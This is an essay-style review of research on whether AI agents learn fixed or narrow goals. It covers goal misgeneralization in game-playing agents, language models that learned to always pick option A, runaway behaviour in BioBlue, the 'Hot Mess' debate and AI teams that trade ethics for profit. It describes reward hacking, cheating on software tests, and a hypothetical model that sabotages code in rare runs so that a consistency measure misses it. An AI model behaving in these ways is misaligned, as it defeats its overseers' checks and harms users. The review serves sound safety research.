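Richard Ngo, the critic of Drexler's services, describes how a capable agent could stay divided. He had earlier argued that as AIs grew more intelligent, they would organise their goals more and more systematically until they became squiggle maximisers. *Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) explores how the AIs themselves might resist this. It treats an agent's goals as subagents that protect their own interests and bargain with a further goal of making the whole set more systematic. Squiggle maximisation is then a limiting case in which that further goal has overwhelming bargaining power.

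The goals in such a coalition can still change. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get their soul into heaven, and who later concludes that souls do not exist. The believer might drop the goal or adapt it, for example into avoiding torture while alive. Ngo expects a coalition to adapt old goals while preserving the influence those goals had gained. Keeping bargains with one's past selves becomes easier as one gains resources, and he hopes that AIs will treat humans similarly.

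It is unclear what would make these bargains binding. An early version of an agent may be too ignorant to predict whether its much smarter successor will keep a promise. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. He calls the whole picture speculative and vague. *Hierarchical Agency* describes the lack of good mathematics for agents composed of other agents as a critical gap in AI safety.

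Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) begin to supply some of this mathematics in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and treat the logarithm of each probability as the agent's utility for that outcome. A weighted sum of the agents' utilities gives the merged agent's distribution. Using log probabilities matches how language models learn to predict text, but predicting an outcome is different from wanting it, so the results may not carry over to goals.

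Suppose two agents both give 90% to a shared favourite outcome. They split the remaining 10% between two other outcomes, the first agent as 8% and 2% and the second as 2% and 8%. With equal weights, the merged agent gives the favourite about 91.8%, and each member's expected utility rises from about −0.375 to −0.360. Lee and colleagues prove that members can all gain in this way only if there are at least three possible outcomes. They also construct groups for which no set of positive weights benefits every member.

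In their model, each member compares merging with acting alone, whereas the factory agents compared the coin flip with a stalemate. An agent that could seize the factory would get 3 tonnes of its own product, so it would have no reason to accept a coin flip worth 1.5 tonnes on average.

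## Which goals trained agents learn, and what network design has to do with it

Experiments can now address part of the dispute over training. If the training data leaves the goal ambiguous, researchers can check whether the agent learns one narrow goal or several, and whether a different network would have learned a different goal. Most of the evidence comes from small networks that play simple video games. Researchers have learned a good deal from it about how training affects goals, but much less about how network design does.

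### Coins, keys and gems

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that competently pursue the wrong goal after training with a correct reward. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of an obstacle course and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the course.

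In the same study, the agent that collected more keys than it could use earned reward only for opening chests, but it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which was displayed in a corner of the screen. This looks more like single-minded pursuit than anything else in the study, since the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. But the agent still opened chests along the way, and the supply of keys was finite.

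Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, either of which was consistent with its training. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They compared two explanations of an agent's path: that it was heading for some goal, or that it was only reacting to whatever was in front of it. In a simple grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for a path that led efficiently to the wrong square and about 7% for one that wandered at random. They noted that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into this framework, so it cannot easily show whether a team has a goal of its own.

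Even the single CoinRun agent did not have one consistent goal. It had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward, and the two shared most of their network. The critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the course, giving its highest estimates when the agent was beside it. The actor had learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

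Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the course later collected coins anywhere in it.

### Several goals in one network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined another of these agents in detail. The agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

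The agent's choices depended partly on the layout. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby led the agent to pursue it. This fits shard theory, which predicts several tendencies that depend on context, better than the idea that the agent had a single proxy goal. Still, the three distances improved the predictions by only 11 percentage points, so much of the agent's behaviour remained unexplained.

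Mini and colleagues then found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases. It changed in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

The network therefore stored this goal in a distributed and redundant way, as Loosemore hoped a safe mind would. Yet the researchers could often send the agent to a place they chose by raising one of the 32,768 activity values at that stage of the network. This did not work for every location, and moving the real cheese worked better. Still, the experiment shows that one strong signal can sometimes dominate a network even when many of its units represent the goal.

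### A ranking of objects instead of one target

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the most systematic study so far. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each target had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Some agents trained on a single target, and others trained on one target and then a second. For 190 of the agents, the training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

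The researchers then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on as a target. Each agent faced each pair 100 times, for about 8.2 million test runs in total. In each run, the researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

The agents could have behaved erratically, since their training gave them no reason to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If two objects have scores *V*<sub>A</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub>, the agent should choose A with probability

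1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>)/400)).

An object 200 points ahead of another should be chosen over it about 76% of the time, and one 400 points ahead about 91% of the time. The scores therefore allow for some randomness but not for circular preferences. Brown and Young calculated them from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out comparisons.

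This is good evidence of coherence, but it does not show that the agents had narrow goals. One stable ranking can cover many objects, and the agents pursued some objects they had never trained on. They ignored most objects, but agents that had trained on more colours and shapes pursued more of them, so variety in training seems to have broadened what the agents pursued. The tests could not show whether any agent would have kept collecting objects forever, because each run ended at the first one.

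Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but this depended on the target. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects. One trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence of all the features, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

### How earlier goals survive later training

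Goals from the first round of training often persisted through the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Old goals could also interfere with learning new ones. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross mostly learned to value red even more, and it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.

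Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which each feature has a weight and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training on a target changes the weights of its features until the target's value reaches a fixed level. If all features are equally easy to learn, the new weights are

**w**′ = **w** + [(*T* − **φ**·**w**) / (**φ**·**φ**)] **φ**,

where **w** is the list of old weights, **φ** has a 1 for each feature of the target and a 0 for every other feature, and *T* is the fixed level. Geometrically, this moves the weights by the shortest route to a point where the target has the value *T*, which mathematicians call a projection.

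Suppose *T* is 2 and all weights start at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a weight of 1 each. A red cross is then worth 1 because it is red. Training on the red cross next adds only 1 more, half to red and half to cross.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
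| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, diamond keeps its old weight, and cross gets only half the weight it would have had without the earlier training. The red diamond is worth 2.5 and the red cross 2, so this agent would still prefer its old target to the one it had just trained on.

In the full model, some features are easier to learn than others. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers and weights that start at zero, training on a red cross gives about 67% of the target's value to its shape, while training on a red diamond gives about 56% to its colour. This matches the different preferences of the agents trained on those two targets.

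The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Its average prediction error, on a scale where zero is perfect, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that used only the last round of training scored 0.204, so the earlier training mattered. A version that included both rounds but ignored their order scored 0.153, almost as well as the full model. The order of training mattered in particular cases but explained little of the overall variation.

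### Colour in one maze, shape in another

Langosco and colleagues' agent chose by colour, whereas Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape. Architecture may not explain this difference, because the studies also used different images, colours, objects and mazes. Both used convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, though Langosco and colleagues' network was much deeper. Brown and Young suggest that the preference for shape reflects a known bias of convolutional networks, but they tested only one architecture, with one training algorithm and one training run per agent.

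Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a different explanation for the earlier result. They found that the original game shrank its images so much that lines disappeared about half the time, while gems disappeared only about a fifth of the time. They fixed this and trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze, and most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

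They then replaced the red line with a green one, and many agents preferred the line. Computer images store red, green and blue in separate channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. An agent that has learned to find a yellow line through the red channel cannot detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses the green channel can detect both objects. The apparent preference for colour over shape was largely a result of which channel the agent happened to use.

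That choice could change from one training run to the next. Ramanauskas and Şimşek kept the network and the procedure the same and changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Some agents then preferred the gem and others preferred the line. In a further set of 512 agents, some had preferences that no other agent shared. Any comparison of two architectures therefore needs many runs of each, or chance differences could be mistaken for effects of design.

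### Changing the training but not the network

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) kept the network the same and changed the training method. Standard training maximises the average reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000. An agent that always goes to the corner scores about 0.999 on average, so standard training does little to correct it.

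Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the agent gets. A second program, the adversary, looks for mazes where the regret is high and gives the agent more of them. An agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the agent learns to look for cheese. The method is called minimax regret because it aims to make the highest regret as low as possible.

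Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the mazes that reveal the wrong goal make up no more than a share *ε* of training, an agent can score within *ε* of the best possible average and still pursue the wrong goal. But they also proved that an agent that comes within *ε* of the lowest possible worst-case regret will also come within *ε* of the best possible reward in any new mix of the same mazes. The second result assumes that the adversary can find the worst mazes.

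In the experiments, standard training produced the wrong goal in the cheese maze until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese away from the corner. All the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% did. The strongest version worked in all three test games even when the right and wrong goals led to different behavior in only one training maze in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze. A more realistic version, which estimated that score from the agent's past attempts, did worse than standard training in a game with keys and chests because its estimates were poor.

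This is strong evidence that training affects the learned goal, since the network was the same throughout. The method still depends on a correct reward in the unusual mazes, so it would not fix a grader that makes mistakes. It also works only if developers can generate the situations that reveal the problem.

The same study found that one design choice, how engineers present information to a network, can influence which goal it learns. An agent was supposed to find the cheese in a maze that also contained a dish, but the two were almost always together in training. The agent received its view of the maze as a stack of grids. When the cheese and the dish appeared in one grid each, standard training fairly reliably taught the agent to pursue the cheese. When the researchers repeated the dish's position in several grids, the agent became much more likely to pursue the dish. The extra grids made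 the wrong goal easier to learn even though they gave the agent no new information, but they did not make the learned goal any narrower.

### Networks that learn to plan

Architecture might also matter by affecting whether a network can plan. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that memory between steps would make learned search more likely. Researchers have looked for learned search in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

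In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained to play a box-pushing game. The agent used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and its designers gave it no explicit model of the game and no planning procedure. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the network's activity at each square and predict whether the agent would later push a box from there, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the network replaced some routes that turned out to be blocked. By altering this activity, the researchers could steer the agent onto a different route.

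*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar network whose box movements could be predicted up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. The network's plans became longer and more accurate with more computation, and six extra thinking steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%. The agent sometimes paced in circles before a push it could not undo, which gave the network more time to improve its plan.

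Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network without recurrence on the puzzle. It also formed a plan that influenced its moves, but most of their other findings about the recurrent network did not hold for this one. Recurrence may therefore change how a network plans without being necessary for planning. This agrees with part of Hubinger and colleagues' prediction, but it is only one comparison.

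It is less clear whether either network is a learned optimiser in their sense, which requires it to search through options and score them. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to a search algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compared the values of several complete plans, but they had low confidence in that result. Both agents planned towards a goal with a clear end, since the puzzle is over once every box is on a target. Agents can therefore learn to plan without having an endless goal, although planning would make an agent with such a goal more effective.

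### Different language models, the same flawed lesson

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) gave an ambiguous reward to ten language models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A. The researchers then shuffled the answers to see which approach each model had learned.

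After this training, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got only 31% of the shuffled problems right, compared with 82% after training with shuffled answers. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, while the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A about 99% of the time. The Qwen2.5 models belong to the same family, so broad differences in architecture do not explain why their results differed. Size alone does not explain the results either, because Llama 3.1 8B is larger than some of the models that mostly kept solving the problems.

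Some models still worked out the right answer and then chose A. An automated judge found that Qwen2.5 3B did this on about 66% of the test problems. The habit could also spread to other subjects. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A for 72–80% of questions on topics such as biology and logic, compared with 24–32% after normal training. Further training on shuffled answers did not always remove the habit, much as old goals persisted in Brown and Young's agents.

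Choosing A is a narrow habit but not single-minded pursuit, because nothing suggests that the models would sacrifice anything else for more chances to choose A. The experiment also does not isolate architecture. The models received the same new training, but they differed in size and earlier training data.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains different architectures in the same way from the start and then compares the goals they learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the training but not the network. Taufeeque and colleagues compared two kinds of network, but they studied planning rather than which of several possible goals the networks had learned. Brown and Young list other architectures as future work.

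A direct test could use a convolutional network, a recurrent network, a transformer and a network that settles in the way Loosemore described. All four would get the same images, mazes, rewards and amount of practice. Researchers would need to compare the goals of networks with about equal skill, because a clumsy agent can look less single-minded just by failing often.

The test mazes would also need to include something the agent could collect without limit, alongside another object that its training had rewarded. This would show whether the agent ever stops collecting one thing to get the other, whereas current tests mostly show which object it goes to first.

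This would not take much computing time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained each agent in about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, 100 runs of each of the four designs would take about 267 hours of processor time, although some designs would probably be slower to train. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used about 1,200 hours for their main experiments.

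## Whether a single language model fixates or behaves inconsistently

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that today's language models do not behave like paperclip maximisers. They found it hard to imagine a current model counting and recounting its user's paperclips until it had consumed the world. They noted that, under the classic arguments, people would expect models to maximise more as their reasoning improved, yet models had become excellent reasoners without appearing to maximise anything.

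Their evidence came mostly from conversations, where a model rarely has a quantity it could keep increasing. Two research projects have tested models more directly, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, models that had to balance two quantities sometimes drifted into increasing only one, without limit. In the other, models' errors on long tasks varied so much between attempts that they did not seem to serve any fixed goal.

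### Balancing two quantities for 100 steps

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, on simple control tasks. Each model attempted each task 10 times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step, it read a few numbers describing the current state and replied with one or two whole numbers. It could also read its earlier actions and their rewards, but it did not need them to choose well.

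| Task | What earned reward | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one level near a target | Staying close to the target, neither too high nor too low | Mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent levels near their targets | The same, for each level separately | Sometimes raised one level far beyond its target |
| Divide up to 10 units per step between two goods | Collecting either good, with less reward for each further unit | Often put everything into one good |
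| Harvest a crop that regrows | A steady harvest that left enough to regrow | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much |

In the tasks with target levels, the model could raise a level by consuming a resource, and small random changes also moved the level up or down. The model could not lower a level, so if one was too high, the right choice was to consume nothing and wait.

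In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second resource at step 31, then 20, 25 and 30 units. With a few interruptions, it kept adding 5 each time until it reached 325 units at step 99. The level of that resource was then 10,984 above its target of 100. Other runs failed less severely. In one, the model did well for about 40 steps but finished 227 above the target.

The models failed differently on the task with two goods. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 to the end it put all 10 units into the first good each time. It finished with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other. If the reward for each good had been the logarithm of its total, one more unit of the neglected good would have been worth about seven times as much as one more of the favoured good. Telling the models that balancing the goods would earn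 more reward improved their results but did not always work. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini was putting everything into the second good by step 6 and never changed back.

The run with two goods comes close to single-minded pursuit, because the model gave up all further gains in one good to get more of the other and never treated any amount as enough. The run that overshot by nearly 11,000 is harder to classify. In the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, GPT-4o mini kept the first level within about 10 units of its target, so it was not sacrificing that objective for the second. It was also failing at the second objective, because it kept raising that level past its target. Overshooting lowered the reward, so a system that maximised its reward would have stopped.

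### Why the models ran away

One possible explanation is that the models imitated their own past actions, which make up most of the text a model has to continue after many steps. The printed runs fit this explanation well. After 15, 20, 25, the obvious next number is 30, regardless of the level. In the run with the hint, the first good's share went 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, which is just as easy to continue.

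A later version of *BioBlue* gives this explanation as its main hypothesis. The hypothesis does not explain why the models showed runaway behavior only when they had two objectives. The task with a single level also produces a list of past actions to copy, and the models handled it well.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that reinforcement learning gives models a habit of treating more as better, which takes over when they are uncertain. They further suggest that developers add up different kinds of reward linearly, as Anthropic did in 2022 when it trained a model to be helpful and harmless. A linear sum can favour neglecting one good, so this could explain the runs with two goods. It does not explain why a level would rise far past its target, or why the models began by balancing.

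Finally, they suggest that long repetition shifts a model's internal activity towards more extreme behaviour. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online account of the project by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, cites a 2026 Anthropic study of a language model. The study found that internal activity associated with desperation helped to cause cheating on software tests. Nobody has examined the models' internal activity during the BioBlue runs, so the suggestion remains a guess.

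If copying is the cause, the program around the model may matter more than the network. A program that showed the model only the current totals would leave it no pattern to continue. Pihlakas and Kuriakose included the history partly to expose this weakness, and they do not report a version without the history.

It is also unclear how often the models failed. Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected runs as examples of the failures and give no overall scores, though they published the raw data. Some runs went well to the end, but Pihlakas and colleagues report that once runaway behaviour had started, the model usually did not recover. They could have counted the failed runs, even though they had good reason not to rely on averages. One run may favour the first good and another the second, and averaging them would make the two goods look balanced. The February 2026 revision discusses the same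 two models, which are now old, so it gives little indication of how today's far more capable systems would perform.

Models have failed in less orderly ways on other long tasks. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test that Pihlakas and colleagues cite, models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. In those runs, models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops of irrelevant text. They lost track of their goal, whereas the BioBlue models seemed to settle on a worse one.

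### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They generally ran a model at least 30 times on the same question and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the right answer. Variance is how much the separate runs differ from that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the error-incoherence:

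error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

For a set of questions, the score is the total variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its average behaviour is exactly right but individual runs are wrong.

Software tests provide a simple case. Count a passed test as 1 and a failed test as 0, and suppose that the model's code passes a certain test in a share *p* of its runs. The squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). They add up to 1 − *p*, so the error-incoherence is

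*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*.

A test that the model passes in nine out of ten runs has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and a test it always fails has an error-incoherence of 0. On software tasks, a high value therefore means that another attempt would probably succeed, but it does not show why the failed attempt went wrong.

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also fixed problems in real software in SWE-bench and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being switched off.

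### Longer reasoning

Error-incoherence rose on all these tasks as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response in nearly every run when asked about being disconnected. The rise was almost the same for every size of Qwen3, although the larger models answered more questions correctly.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had clearly higher error-incoherence.

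*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* explains this comparison differently. A long argument can make a plausible case for more of the available answers than a short one, which may be able to support only one or two. The wider spread of answers would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

A further experiment suggests that longer reasoning does not by itself cause the inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues changed the models' settings to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning at an unchanged setting may be a sign that the model is having difficulty with the task and repeatedly changing its approach, which could lead to different answers.

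### Larger models

Model size had a less consistent effect. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors overall on both the easy and the hardest questions.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers (about 47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The researchers had removed randomness from the networks' choices, so variance here meant differences between starting points.

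The third comparison was a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who is also an author of the 2026 paper. His "hot mess theory" proposed that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. He recruited 14 scientists, some of whom listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. One group then ranked the list by intelligence and another ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

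Sohl-Dickstein called the results suggestive rather than definitive. His raters disagreed widely about coherence, and he suggested that people may see a clever animal as incoherent because they do not understand what it is doing. The instructions also combined several ideas, including whether an entity optimises one fixed utility function and whether it undermines itself. A person with many interests could do badly on the first criterion without undermining themselves.

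He also pointed out that a less coherent system can be more effective, because its effectiveness is roughly its ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. If ability grows tenfold and the coherent share falls by half, the system becomes five times as effective, so inconsistency does not make a very capable system harmless.

### The dispute over the measure

Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced systems are more likely to fail by behaving inconsistently than by pursuing a stable wrong goal. In the accompanying blog post, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

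The pseudonymous critic RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that the experiments do not support predictions of this kind. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can be close to 1 for a system that rarely makes mistakes. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything can score 0, even though it pursues no goal. RobertM adds that the small transformers missed their target because they lacked skill, so their failures are poor evidence about what a capable system would try to do.

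In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an author of the paper defends the results on model size. Two of the three main comparisons, the survey of opinions and the tiny transformers, show a clear link between greater intelligence and higher error-incoherence. But the third, which used real language models, had mixed results, and RobertM notes that Gemma 3, another family of models, became less inconsistent with size on four of five groups of questions.

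The authors accepted part of the criticism and replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in the blog post. One of them said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, since the study compares separate runs. The study did not examine whether the errors within a single run fit together.

Comparing separate runs can hide a harmful goal. RobertM objects that the paper assumes models don't scheme against their developers. The author replies that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome people did not want. This is true only if the schemer acts on its plan in most runs. Suppose a model sabotages a program in one run out of a hundred, always in the same way and for the same purpose, and does the job correctly in the rest. The test that detects the sabotage passes 99% of the time, so the error-incoherence is 0.99.

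The tasks also had clear right answers and, in the researchers' view, no meaningful reward misspecification. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the model's departure from its training objective, and that objective's departure from what people wanted. They expect the first part to shrink along with variance as models improve, while the second remains. For example, if a faulty objective is the only source of bias and contributes 0.1, the squared bias is 0.01. With a variance of 0.09, error-incoherence is 0.9. If better training cuts the variance to 0.0025, error-incoherence falls to 0.2. The findings therefore offer little reassurance about models that learn to score well with a faulty grader, and Hägele and colleagues call for more work on that problem.

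### How a fixated model can look inconsistent

The two projects conflict less than they seem to, because a model can fixate within each run and still vary between runs. Suppose a model should give 5 units to each of two goods, but it gives all 10 to the first good in half its runs and all 10 to the second in the other half. It fixates in every run, but its average across runs is correct, so its bias is zero and its error-incoherence is 1.

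In some BioBlue runs the model favoured the first good, and in others it favoured the second. Hägele and colleagues' method could have classed much of that behaviour as inconsistent. Their results are good evidence that the models they tested do not give the same wrong answer in every run, but much weaker evidence that a model will not become fixated during a particular long task.

### Averaging parallel runs

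Error-incoherence is more directly useful for predicting the effect of combining several attempts. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16 on some task. Averaging the outputs of *E* independent runs divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged.

| Runs averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
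| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Combining sixteen parallel runs removes three-quarters of the error, but most of the remaining error is systematic. People who saw only the combined output would see a system that was more accurate and more consistent in its mistakes.

Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini on GPQA. They had the model answer each question 320 times by estimating the probability that each option was correct, then averaged these estimates in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, bias did not change, and error-incoherence dropped.

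Voting has a similar effect, making a model more consistent on a question whether it usually gets that question right or wrong. If a model answers one question correctly in 60% of its runs and another in 40%, a majority vote of 25 independent runs gets the first right about 85% of the time and the second only about 15%.

Parallel designs of this kind protect against fixation only if the runs fixate on different things. Averaging a run that puts all 10 units into the first good with one that puts all 10 into the second gives a balanced 5 and 5. But if training has biased the model toward the first good, every copy has that bias and averaging preserves it. Using different models would help if their biases differed, although Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of capable models are becoming more alike.

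The runs also have to stay independent. If 16 copies of a model chose each action together and all read the same record of past actions, a pattern in that record could bias every copy in the same direction. Separate records would avoid this, but each copy would then need its own version of the task. An exam question is easy to duplicate, but a real-world task often can't be duplicated, because a system cannot send 16 different emails and then average the results. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about irreversible actions.

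### An experiment to separate fixation from inconsistency

Researchers could separate the two by adapting BioBlue's task with two goods and running it on current models. They would save each run at the point where the model began to favour one good, then continue it 30 times under each of several conditions. The table shows the expected results if the model is pursuing that good, copying its past actions or making random errors.

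| Condition | Pursuing one good | Copying past actions | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Most continuations favour the same good | Most continuations favour the same good | Continuations differ |
| Show current totals but no past actions | The model still favours that good | The model returns to balance | Continuations differ |
| Swap the order in which the model must list the goods | The model moves its units to the good's new position | The model keeps putting units in the old position | Continuations differ |

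The researchers would need to score each run separately before averaging. Let *s* be the share of the harvest that goes to the first good over a run. The average of *s* could be 0.5 whether or not the model fixates, but the average of (*s* − 0.5)² would distinguish the two cases. This second average is 0.25 if the whole harvest goes to a single good in every run, and about 0.0025 if the model picks one good at random at each of 100 steps.

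They could also let the model end the task at any time without penalty. A model that was only copying its own earlier outputs might stop as soon as it could. A model would be much closer to the paperclip maximiser if it kept collecting the same good after the reward for more had become negligible, and gave up something else it valued to do so.

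## Whether teams of AI agents hold to their constraints better than one agent

Agents in a team divide the work, exchange messages and approve each other's results, so they influence one another in ways that independent parallel runs do not. Drexler and others who favour divided designs hope that some agents will catch problems that others miss. If they are right, a team should be less likely than a single agent to sacrifice everything else to its main objective. Researchers have begun to test this by giving the same task to one agent and to a team running on the same model.

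### One consultant against a whole firm

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison so far. It tests two kinds of team, mainly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

The first was a consultancy in which managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote a proposal for the client. The researchers wrote ten client requests, each modelled on a real enforcement action by a US federal agency. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% within 18 months, and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities, who extend their loans and pay late fees. The single agent received the same request and a list of the firm's roles, and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its proposal.

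The second was a software team, in which a project manager split a job among coding agents that approved each other's work. One task was to build a news recommender, and the other was to build a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. False articles attracted more views than true ones, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the business goal conflicted with the ethical one in both tasks.

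Every result received a business score and an ethics score. Language models from several companies graded the proposals from 1 to 7, using an ethics rubric adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. For the software, the researchers calculated the scores from article views, misinformation, treatment costs and missed cases of sepsis.

Across the 12 tasks, the Opus 4.1 teams did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on ethics. In the consultancy, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on the seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored close to 7, which explains some of the gap. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points.

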